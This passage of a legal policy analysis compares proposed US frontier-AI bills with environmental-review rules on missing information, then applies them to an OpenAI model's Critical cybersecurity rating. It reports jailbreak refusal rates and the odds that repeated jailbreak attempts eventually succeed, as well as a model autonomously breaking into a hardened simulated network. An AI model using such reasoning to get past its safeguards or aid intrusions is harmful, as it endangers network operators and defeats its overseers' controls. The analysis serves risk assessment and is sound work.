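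The draft would have set heavier penalties than the states do. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the draft's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day with the states' caps of $1 million to $3 million. Under the draft, a violation that lasted 30 days could bring a penalty of up to $30 million.

The draft also covered more kinds of harm because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, it did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If a model stole $2 million from each of 600 businesses in unconnected attacks, the $1.2 billion total would pass the draft's threshold, but each theft would fall far below the state laws' threshold.

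Most of the opposition concerned a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful on balance. The consumer group Public Citizen raised an objection closer to the problem of missing information, complaining that the draft would defer to federal testing frameworks "that do not yet exist" (quoted in Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*).

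In July the sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers. All must publish a report before or at a model's release that includes the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under their framework. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a framework and hire an annual auditor. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence.

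Under the bill, the regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Officials must take account of gains in efficiency, which could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power than before. If such a model fell below the threshold, the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it.

### How FRONTIER weighs benefits against catastrophe

The July text requires assessors to judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. This brings back the 1978 rule's requirement to weigh need against risk.

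To illustrate what the test requires, suppose a model has a 75% chance of producing benefits worth $40 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Weighted benefit | Weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| 3 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $30 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $30 billion | $100 billion | Not acceptable |

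The decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 3 in 1,000, and nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. The test also allows a higher risk as the expected benefits grow. If the developer could show that $1 trillion in benefits was certain, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 10. The bill also lacks the Ninth Circuit's requirement, from the herbicide cases, that an assessor who cannot estimate the probability assume the worse figure.

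The assessor would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the assessor would then have a week to give an opinion on whether this was enough. The public would see a redacted version of the assessor's report. Assessments would take place on a regular schedule rather than when models are released, although the Under Secretary could order an extra one after a major change.

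A developer would face penalties for failing to hire the assessor, give it access or respond to its report, but the section lists no penalty for rejecting the assessor's advice. FRONTIER resembles NEPA in that respect, except that an independent assessor writes the report, whereas under NEPA the agency does.

An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must give written reasons and apply any relevant methods the department has published, but can still act if there are none. This power makes FRONTIER better at handling a new hazard at this stage than CEQ's 1986 rule, which relied on accepted methods.

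### Which bills would let the government stop a release

Trahan revised FRONTIER in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). A bipartisan House group has written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also been negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises its reported terms.

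| Proposal | Who would check the model | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Licensed private assessors | Emergency order if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| FRONTIER, November revision | Licensed private assessors | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
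| SAFE | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Senate talks, as of September | Not settled | Power to block some unsafe models, which a company could challenge in court |

The proposals differ most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer may release such a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the developer must wait for officials to approve the model, which they could do despite the uncertainty. SAFE would require models to meet the government's standards before release or internal use, so the outcome would depend on what those standards require.

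SAFE covers more of the development process than the others. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. They think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. A statement written only at release would not cover such research.

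Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

None of these proposals has become law. Any bill still pending when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

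### Traces of the older environmental rules

The enacted laws and the July FRONTIER text contain parts of the NEPA rules on missing information, but none requires a developer to describe the worst case.

| Older requirement | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State what is unknown (1978 and 1986) | The EU Code's explanation of uncertainties; the FRONTIER assessor's account of what limited its work | SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent |
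| Weigh need against risk (1978) | FRONTIER's test of benefits against catastrophic risk | FRONTIER sets a standard, where the 1978 rule left the balance to the agency |
| Describe the worst case and its likelihood (1978) | The EU Code's scenarios and estimates of probability and severity | The company chooses the scenarios, and none has to be the worst |
| Evaluate the harm with accepted methods (1986) | The EU Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods | The Code also requires an estimate of probability, which the 1986 rule made optional |
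| Analyse a prescribed scenario (chemical plants) | Lists of harms and casualty thresholds | No regulator fixes the assumptions |

The EU Code comes closest to the 1986 rule, but goes further by requiring a decision at the end.

The requirement that a FRONTIER assessor describe any limits on its work may be more useful than it looks. An assessor who had only two weeks with a model, or no reliable test for a certain ability, would have to report it. But the assessor could meet this requirement without explaining how bad the consequences might be if the untested ability proved dangerous.

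The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion define which harms count but do not prescribe a scenario. An AI counterpart to the EPA's scenario for a chlorine tank would have to specify, for instance, that a thief has copied the weights and removed the safeguards, and how much computing power the thief controls.

SAFE's government-set standards could include a prescribed scenario, but the sponsors did not list one, or a duty to assess the worst case, when they announced the outline. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would have had the Energy Department test models and collect data on the likelihood of serious incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

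### Who should run the tests?

Supporters of FRONTIER value its narrow scope and its use of private assessors. Representative Scott Franklin praises it for covering only a handful of companies and sparing start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that the July version would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

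The main argument for private assessors starts from the lack of good tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It predicts that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to develop the science of testing, which now depends on a few small organisations and whatever access they can negotiate. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, calls for verifiers to compete and be held accountable for real-world outcomes, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

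Under FRONTIER, assessors are accountable mostly through their licences. The regulator must revoke an assessor's licence if the models it has verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. Assessors therefore have a good reason to record the problems they find. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The developer also chooses and hires the assessor, and assessors competing for a few very large clients may hesitate to be known as the strictest, although the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest.

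The regulator that the FRONTIER Act would create may be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, although almost everything else in the bill depends on that official. The new office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). CEQ was itself short of staff when it promised guidance on its 1986 rule.

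The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, doubts that private assessors are necessary under a proposed framework that would require models to pass a check before release. With roughly five frontier developers, it says, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new assessment industry. It also warns that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the agency would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release.

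SAFE would have government evaluators assess AI systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Using government evaluators would stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but the evaluators could not run tests that do not yet exist.

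Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. For the first year and a half, the government could therefore stop a release it already believed to be dangerous, but it would not yet have the evaluators who might discover the danger.

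## Legal and practical limits on compelling private AI developers

NEPA does not apply to a private model release, however dangerous, unless a federal agency funds, controls or approves it. Two cases about new technologies show how much federal involvement courts require.

### When NEPA reaches a private technology

In 1982 two scientists at the University of California asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to apply genetically altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria trigger frost, and the scientists hoped the altered ones would displace them and protect the crops. NIH had banned the deliberate release of such organisms in 1976, but in 1978 it let its director make exceptions. Its advisory committee first backed the experiment by 7 votes to 5. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved it by 19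 to 0.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), Judge Skelly Wright, who had also written the reactor opinion, upheld an order stopping the experiment until NIH had assessed it properly. In its minutes, the committee covered the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, which it took almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The committee acknowledged that insects or wind might carry a few bacteria away, but did not discuss what those bacteria might then do. Wright added that NIH could not avoid an EIS by saying the effects were unknown, because CEQ's rules at the time counted highly uncertain effects as a reason to write one.

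The university objected that NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright answered that a court can stop a private party from acting without legally required federal approval. The university needed that approval because it took NIH money for genetic research. Companies could submit experiments to NIH voluntarily, but the trial judge had declined to block NIH from approving those because he doubted he had jurisdiction.

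Federal money alone may not make a project a "major federal action", which is what triggers NEPA. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming that it might create a black hole or a runaway reaction that would destroy the Earth. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the construction cost, and had a non-voting observer on the governing council. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because the American share was too small and the government had minimal control. Earlier courts had found no major federal action where the government paid 10%, 6% or 1.6% of a project's cost. She also refused to count money that the government had budgeted but not yet paid.

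The alleged harm was about as severe as possible, but its severity did not affect the result. A court considers who funds and controls a project before it considers how dangerous the project is. In 2023, Congress added similar exclusions to NEPA, based on federal funding and control.

A duty to file a report with a federal agency would probably not make NEPA apply either. LSU Law Center's *Major NEPA Cases* summarises *Flint Ridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about land developers who had to file disclosure statements with the federal housing department. A statement took effect after 30 days unless the department found it incomplete or inaccurate. The Court held that the department did not have to write an EIS, which it could not have finished in 30 days.

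| Federal role in a model's release | Closest precedent | Would NEPA probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials get early access if the developer agrees | Voluntary submissions to NIH | No |
| The developer must file a report but needs no approval | *Flint Ridge* | No |
| A federal grant covers a small share of the cost | *Sancho* | No |
| The developer needs a federal licence or approval | *Heckler* | Yes, unless Congress exempts it |
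| A federal agency develops and releases its own model | The breeder reactor programme | Yes, if it may significantly affect the environment |

The voluntary early access of up to 30 days under the June 2026 executive order belongs in the first row. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Opponents of a release might argue that officials had approved it in practice, as officials seemed to do with GPT-5.6, but the opponents would have to prove a degree of control that the order disclaims.

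A compulsory approval, such as the MONITOR Act would create, is the clearest way to bring a model's release under NEPA. Even then, the review would cover only environmental effects, so it might include an engineered pathogen that could spread among wildlife but leave out large-scale fraud. If a data centre needed a federal permit, the agency would review the site's use of land, water and power, not the model that the company trains there.

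### The right not to give an opinion

A new statute could impose the duty on developers directly, but it would face a First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak. NEPA largely avoids this objection because a federal agency takes responsibility for the EIS, and the agency has no free-speech right to withhold its views. How strictly a court would review the new statute depends on what it requires companies to say.

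| What the law makes a company say | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information | Little more than a rational reason |
| Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Non-commercial speech, including opinions on public controversies | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

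The standard in the last row is called strict scrutiny, and few laws meet it. The Ninth Circuit applied it in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) to an impact-assessment duty in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, an online business had to assess whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, among other risks. It also had to plan how to reduce any risk it found before children got access. The state's attorney general could demand the report but had to keep it confidential.

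California argued that the duty was incidental to regulating how companies use children's data and did not force anyone to express a message. The judges disagreed, because a company cannot estimate the risk of exposure to harmful content without first deciding which content is harmful. The state's example was a pupil who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject, and whether that extra material is harmful is a matter of opinion. California also pointed out that the public would not see the reports, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government receives the compelled speech.

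The court concluded that the duty was probably unconstitutional. It thought California could have protected children by less restrictive means, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws.

Less than three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California social media law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law required companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and what action they had taken on posts in each category. The state called this "only a transparency measure" and noted that a company without a definition could say so. The court replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" It thought that even declining to define hate speech would reveal a company's view on a contested subject.

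Both rulings leave room for laws that require factual reports. In *NetChoice*, the court contrasted the children's law with a privacy rule that makes large companies disclose figures such as how many people have asked them to delete data. It added that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". In *X Corp.*, the court did not decide whether California could make companies publish their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them. Two other appeals courts had applied the most lenient test to similar general disclosure requirements in Texas and Florida.

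Goldman (2024), a law professor who filed a brief in *NetChoice*, expects the ruling to help defeat risk-assessment duties in AI laws as well (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*). A broad reading of the ruling would affect many existing laws. National Law Review's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US?* counts 18 state privacy laws that require assessments of high-risk data use. But the court said the fear that its reasoning threatened other assessment schemes was "misguided".

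A release assessment would mix facts and opinions. A model's score of 300 out of 500 on questions about pathogens is a fact, as is the number of hours outside testers spent with the model. An estimate of the chance that the model will contribute to a mass killing is an opinion on a contested subject, so a developer could argue that the most lenient test does not apply. The state could reply that this opinion concerns a physical danger from the developer's own product, whereas the children's law required opinions about which speech was harmful. That reply would be weaker for a duty to assess "harmful manipulation", one of the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, because a model manipulates people through what it tells them.

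A prescribed scenario would require less opinion from the developer, which would only work out what follows from the government's assumptions. But the judges in *X Corp.* objected to making companies describe their practices "in language prescribed by the State", so the report should state that the assumptions are the government's. Alternatively, the developer could hand over its test results and let the regulator write the assessment. The company would then report only facts, in an arrangement close to NEPA's for private projects that need a federal permit.

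### The rulings of 2026

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has raised similar objections to a California law on training data. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company regards this as both forced speech and forced disclosure of trade secrets.

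In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that he ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Even if California eventually wins, the result would not settle whether a state can require a worst-case analysis, because a summary of datasets is much more factual than a forecast of catastrophe.

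About a week after Bernal's ruling, the children's law returned to the appeals court, after a trial judge had suspended the entire act for a second time. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that suspension because NetChoice, the trade association that brought the suit, had not shown the full range of businesses and activities the act covered. The impact-assessment duty remained suspended. An AI developer seeking to strike down a whole assessment law would therefore need evidence of how the law applied across the industry. That would be easier if the law required the same kind of opinion from every company it covered. NetChoice succeeded against the impact-assessment duty on that basis in 2024.

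### Secrets in an assessment

Some of what a developer learns from testing would be useful to attackers. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, attackers could follow a precise description of it until the developer fixes the weakness. A list of the weapon-making steps that the model got right would show criminals where it could help them, and details of the company's security would help someone steal the model's weights.

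Other findings, such as the sources of the training data or the technique behind a new ability, are mainly valuable to competitors. xAI told the court that the training-data law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and force it to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Trade secrets and security weaknesses need different rules because a developer can often publish a weakness safely once it has fixed it, while a trade secret may stay valuable for years.

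The simplest protection is to let the developer redact sensitive details before publishing the assessment. But the developer then decides what counts as sensitive and may be tempted to hide results that are merely embarrassing. A law could require the developer to state the subject of each redaction and the reason for it, and to let a regulator compare the public version with the original.

Developers could instead file the full assessment with a regulator, much as chemical companies file worst-case scenarios that the public can read only under strict limits. The regulator could act on details that nobody should publish, but it would also hold sensitive information about every leading developer, making it an attractive target for spies. The June 2026 executive order calls for protections against leaks and insiders when developers give officials early access. Confidential filing also weakens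 public pressure. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit noted that keeping the reports confidential might make them less effective at informing the public.

An independent auditor sees the evidence and publishes a conclusion. This can keep the evidence inside the company, but the public has to trust an auditor the developer may have chosen.

A law could combine all three methods. Suppose testers get usable instructions for making a pathogen in 3 of 200 attempts. The public version could include the safeguards' 1.5% failure rate on dangerous biological questions and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The regulator would receive the name of the pathogen and the prompts that worked, and the auditor would repeat the test after the fix. Readers could judge how serious the failure was without learning how to reproduce it.

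### One document for a changing model

The median EIS took 2.2 years in 2024. At that pace, a developer that released a major model every four months would release six more before finishing the EIS for the first.

Lawsuits can add further delay. The California scientists applied to NIH in September 1982 and received approval in June 1983. A judge stopped the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin, and the appeals court upheld his order in 1985. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result in *Heckler* but warned that it would be "a national catastrophe" if such lawsuits crippled genetic engineering. He thought the scientists on NIH's committee had good reason to see no risk, and that the main purpose of a fuller assessment was to reassure the public.

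Assessing a model should take less time than assessing a dam, because testers do not have to survey wildlife through the seasons. The 30 days in the executive order may be enough to run established tests, but they are probably too few to invent a test for a new ability. They are also shorter than the 45-day comment period alone under the old NEPA regulations.

Timing would be a problem even if the assessment were quick. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, then add tools, train it further or loosen its safeguards. A single assessment at launch comes too late to address the risks from internal use and may not describe the model that people are using six months later.

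*Heckler* suggests a way to divide the work of assessment. Wright explained that an agency must assess an action at the "point of commitment", which NIH had not reached in 1978 because it could still refuse each experiment. He also distinguished between a programmatic statement, which covers the broad effects of a whole programme, and a specific statement, which covers one action. He did not order NIH to write a programmatic statement but told it to consider whether it should.

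A developer could likewise publish a yearly assessment of its general risks, security and testing methods. It would add a short supplement at each point of commitment, before it gave a model wide access to its own systems, opened the model to the public or published the weights.

The law would also need a rule for when updates between those points require a new supplement. It might require one if a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities rose by 10 points. If that rise were measured from the previous update, five updates of 4 points each could raise the score by 20 points without requiring a supplement. The law would therefore have to measure the rise from the last assessment.

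### California's duty to reduce harm

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 starts with an impact study, as NEPA does. A state or local agency must write an environmental impact report before it approves a project that may do significant harm, including a private project that needs its permit. But the agency may not then approve the project as proposed if feasible alternatives or mitigation measures would substantially reduce the harm. For each significant effect, it must make at least one of these findings:

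1. it has required changes that avoid or substantially reduce the harm;
2. another public agency has the power to require the changes, and has done so or should;
3. economic, legal, social, technological or other considerations make the measures infeasible.

If significant harm remains, the agency can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also monitor the measures it has required.

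Under this rule, the Forest Service would have had to route the Methow Valley resort's lifts and roads away from wildlife where feasible. It could have used the second finding to leave the rezoning of private land to the county, then approved the resort because it thought the benefits of skiing outweighed the remaining loss of deer. California's duty therefore changes the conditions of an approval more often than it prevents one.

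An AI version would forbid a developer from releasing a model with a known serious danger without a workable safeguard that was available. If tests showed that the model could help people make a pathogen, the developer might have to limit that ability to vetted researchers or show why it could not. Safeguards that competitors already used would be good evidence of what was feasible.

The California model has two gaps when applied to AI. It relies on a public agency that can withhold a permit, and without such an agency the developer would decide for itself which safeguards were feasible. The duty to mitigate also depends on identifying a significant harm, so a developer that found no danger because it had no suitable test would have nothing to mitigate. Legislators would still need a rule for missing information, such as requiring the developer to restrict access to the model until it could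 test for the danger.

Some safeguards would raise the free-speech problem again. The court in *NetChoice* objected to the children's law partly because the duty to reduce risks would have led companies to suppress lawful content. Requiring a model to refuse to discuss a subject is closer to a restriction on speech than requiring a developer to secure its weights, which is a rule about conduct. The state would still have a strong case if the subject were how to make a nerve agent.

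### The human impact statement

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2026) draws on California law to propose a "human impact statement" for algorithms. The article first appeared in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2019 and went online again in January 2026, so the proposal predates the laws on frontier models. The article is mainly about software that discriminates, for example in hiring or lending, and does not deal with catastrophic risk.

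Under the proposal, a company would identify the groups its software might affect, examine how its errors would affect each one, and look for less discriminatory alternatives. It would then explain its choice and test the software again after deploying it. The people responsible for compliance would be separate from those who wrote the software.

Katyal wants the commitment to be "substantive, rather than procedural", but she bases it on a California provision about the fair treatment of people of all races, cultures and income levels, not on the duty to adopt feasible mitigation. The company would promise to be fair and to consider ways of reducing harm, but would have no legal duty to adopt them. She proposed the statement as self-regulation because she saw little prospect of government action at the time, although she thought such action would be much more effective. She also writes that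 environmental impact statements require action when they reveal harm. This is broadly true in California, but *Robertson* held that NEPA imposes no such duty.

Katyal recognises that a company's self-interest could reduce the statement to a formality. Her main remedy is to protect whistleblowers, since employees may know about problems that trade secrecy hides from everyone else. This could help at a frontier developer too, where staff may be the only people who know that a published assessment left out a worrying result.

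A frontier developer could adopt, with little change, her comparison of alternatives and her separation of compliance staff from programmers. The analysis of errors by group would be less useful for catastrophic risk. To make the statement substantive, as California's environmental law is, legislators would have to require the developer to adopt the feasible safeguards it identified and let a regulator refuse a release without them.

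## One AI release assessed under three rules for missing information

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, in November 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety policy. Under that policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The release is a useful test of the older rules because evaluators have measured part of the danger unusually well and have hardly measured the rest.

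### What the evaluators measured

The best evidence is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models try to break into. In April, a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

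*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test took five months of work with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Three OpenAI models then attempted it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
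| Median cost of using the model | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can usually succeed against this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the real rate is probably higher. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because the model attacked the same one in every run.

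Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three ways the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier model, provides some evidence on the first of these. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion probably matters much more when defenders are looking for intruders, so the model may be less capable against an alert company than its success on an unwatched network suggests.

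OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker making 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should find it harder, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, which might catch them before the twentieth attempt. The 91.5% refusal rate does not carry over to the newer model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

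### Applying the 1978 rule

Suppose OpenAI had to follow the 1978 rule before the release, choosing among a general release, access for vetted users only, and delay. It would first have to disclose each gap in its information, then work out which gaps it could afford to fill.

| Missing information | Could OpenAI obtain it? | Duty under the 1978 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the setup error | Yes, probably within days | Obtain it if essential |
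| Success against an active security team | Yes, probably within weeks | Obtain it if essential |
| How long a determined group could misuse the public version | Partly, by paying testers to try | Obtain what testing can show; treat the rest as unobtainable |
| Success in an attack lasting months | Only after a long delay | Worst-case analysis if essential; otherwise disclose the gap |
| How many attackers would use the model, and the total harm | No known way before release | Worst-case analysis if OpenAI goes ahead |

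The test against a security team is the clearest case for more research. The gap was already known, since the AI Security Institute had noted earlier in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Twelve more runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, and ten defenders paid $20,000 each for a month's work would add $200,000. OpenAI could hardly call that exorbitant for information that might determine whether the release should be general or restricted.

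Longer attacks are harder to test. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) said that AI systems able to automate months-long campaigns might be only a few years away. A successful run on Zero Energy typically took less than a day, but a realistic test of a six-month campaign would take up to six months. OpenAI released its two Astra models less than three months apart. Because the 1978 rule counted delay as a cost, OpenAI could plausibly argue that such a test was too expensive. If it also persuaded a court that the test result was important but not essential, it could use the loophole Rosenbaum noticed.

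The last row of the table would still apply. Before a model is available, nobody knows how to count the criminals who will use it, and their number clearly matters to the decision. OpenAI would have to weigh the need for the model against the risk. Part of the benefit would be better security, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. If OpenAI then chose a general release, it would have to write a worst-case analysis.

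### Writing the worst case

A reasonable worst case might begin with a well-funded group bypassing the safeguards and attacking many electricity companies at once. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a post that its author calls preliminary and tentative, considers how an attack on the grid could do more than $100 billion of damage. It builds on "Business Blackout", a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's. CEQ's old guidance would also have required analysis of more likely and less drastic events, such as ransom attacks on hospitals or the theft of customer records.

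The harm depends partly on how the attackers gained access to the model. If they use OpenAI's service, the company can suspend their accounts, so the damage depends partly on how quickly it notices them. If they have stolen the weights, OpenAI cannot switch the model off. The analysis would have to treat theft separately, because a worst case based only on misuse of the public service would assume that OpenAI could cut off the attackers' access.

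OpenAI might try to avoid the duty by comparing the new model with the old one. In the Galveston case, Judge Gee excused agencies from analysing disasters that a project would not make significantly more likely. GPT-6 Astra had been publicly available since September with the same Critical rating, and it also solved Zero Energy. The new model does so in about a third of the time and for about 40% of the cost. It is debatable whether that makes a national disaster significantly more likely. A company that releases a slightly stronger model every few months could also repeat the argument each time, so the comparison should start from the last model for which the developer wrote a full worst-case analysis.

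The rule also required an indication of probability. For this worst case to happen, attackers would have to get past the safeguards, keep their access long enough, break into defended networks and turn the break-ins into lasting damage. The tests provide some evidence about whether attackers could get past the safeguards and break into the networks, but almost none about whether they could keep their access or cause lasting damage. OpenAI could have satisfied the 1978 text by honestly writing that a break-in at a poorly defended company was plausible, that a national disaster was much less likely, and that it could not put a number on the probability of such a disaster.

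### Applying the 1986 rule

The risk of break-ins easily meets the 1986 rule's standard of credible scientific evidence. A government institute repeated the test a dozen times on a network whose design independent specialists had reviewed. Constantin reports that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

OpenAI would also have to report responsible opposing views. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the institute saw the same model get through a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings could be right, because a network of individually secure computers may still have a weak connection between two of them, or Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened". A reader would need both results to judge how far either one applies to a real company.

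The analysis might omit the $100 billion blackout. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but it was restored within hours. That is credible evidence that cyberattacks can cause blackouts, but no comparable attack has caused a national blackout lasting weeks. OpenAI could therefore discuss the smaller event, dismiss the larger one as conjecture and give no probability for either. The Minerals Management Service reasoned similarly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

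The rule's other standard, that an agency use generally accepted methods, would not exclude cyber ranges or jailbreak tests, which developers and governments use routinely. Those methods measure what a model can do, but the methods for estimating the resulting harm are much newer.

### From a test score to an expected loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) proposes one such method. The analyst writes a scenario and divides its risk into four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. The analyst first estimates a baseline for each quantity in a world with little or no use of AI, based on past cases, intelligence about attackers and expert judgment. The analyst then uses evidence such as a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much AI would raise each quantity.

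Suppose 50 groups each launch 4 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected result is 10 successes and a loss of $200 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the number of attacks per group and the success rate, the expected result rises to 80 successes and a loss of $1.6 billion a year.

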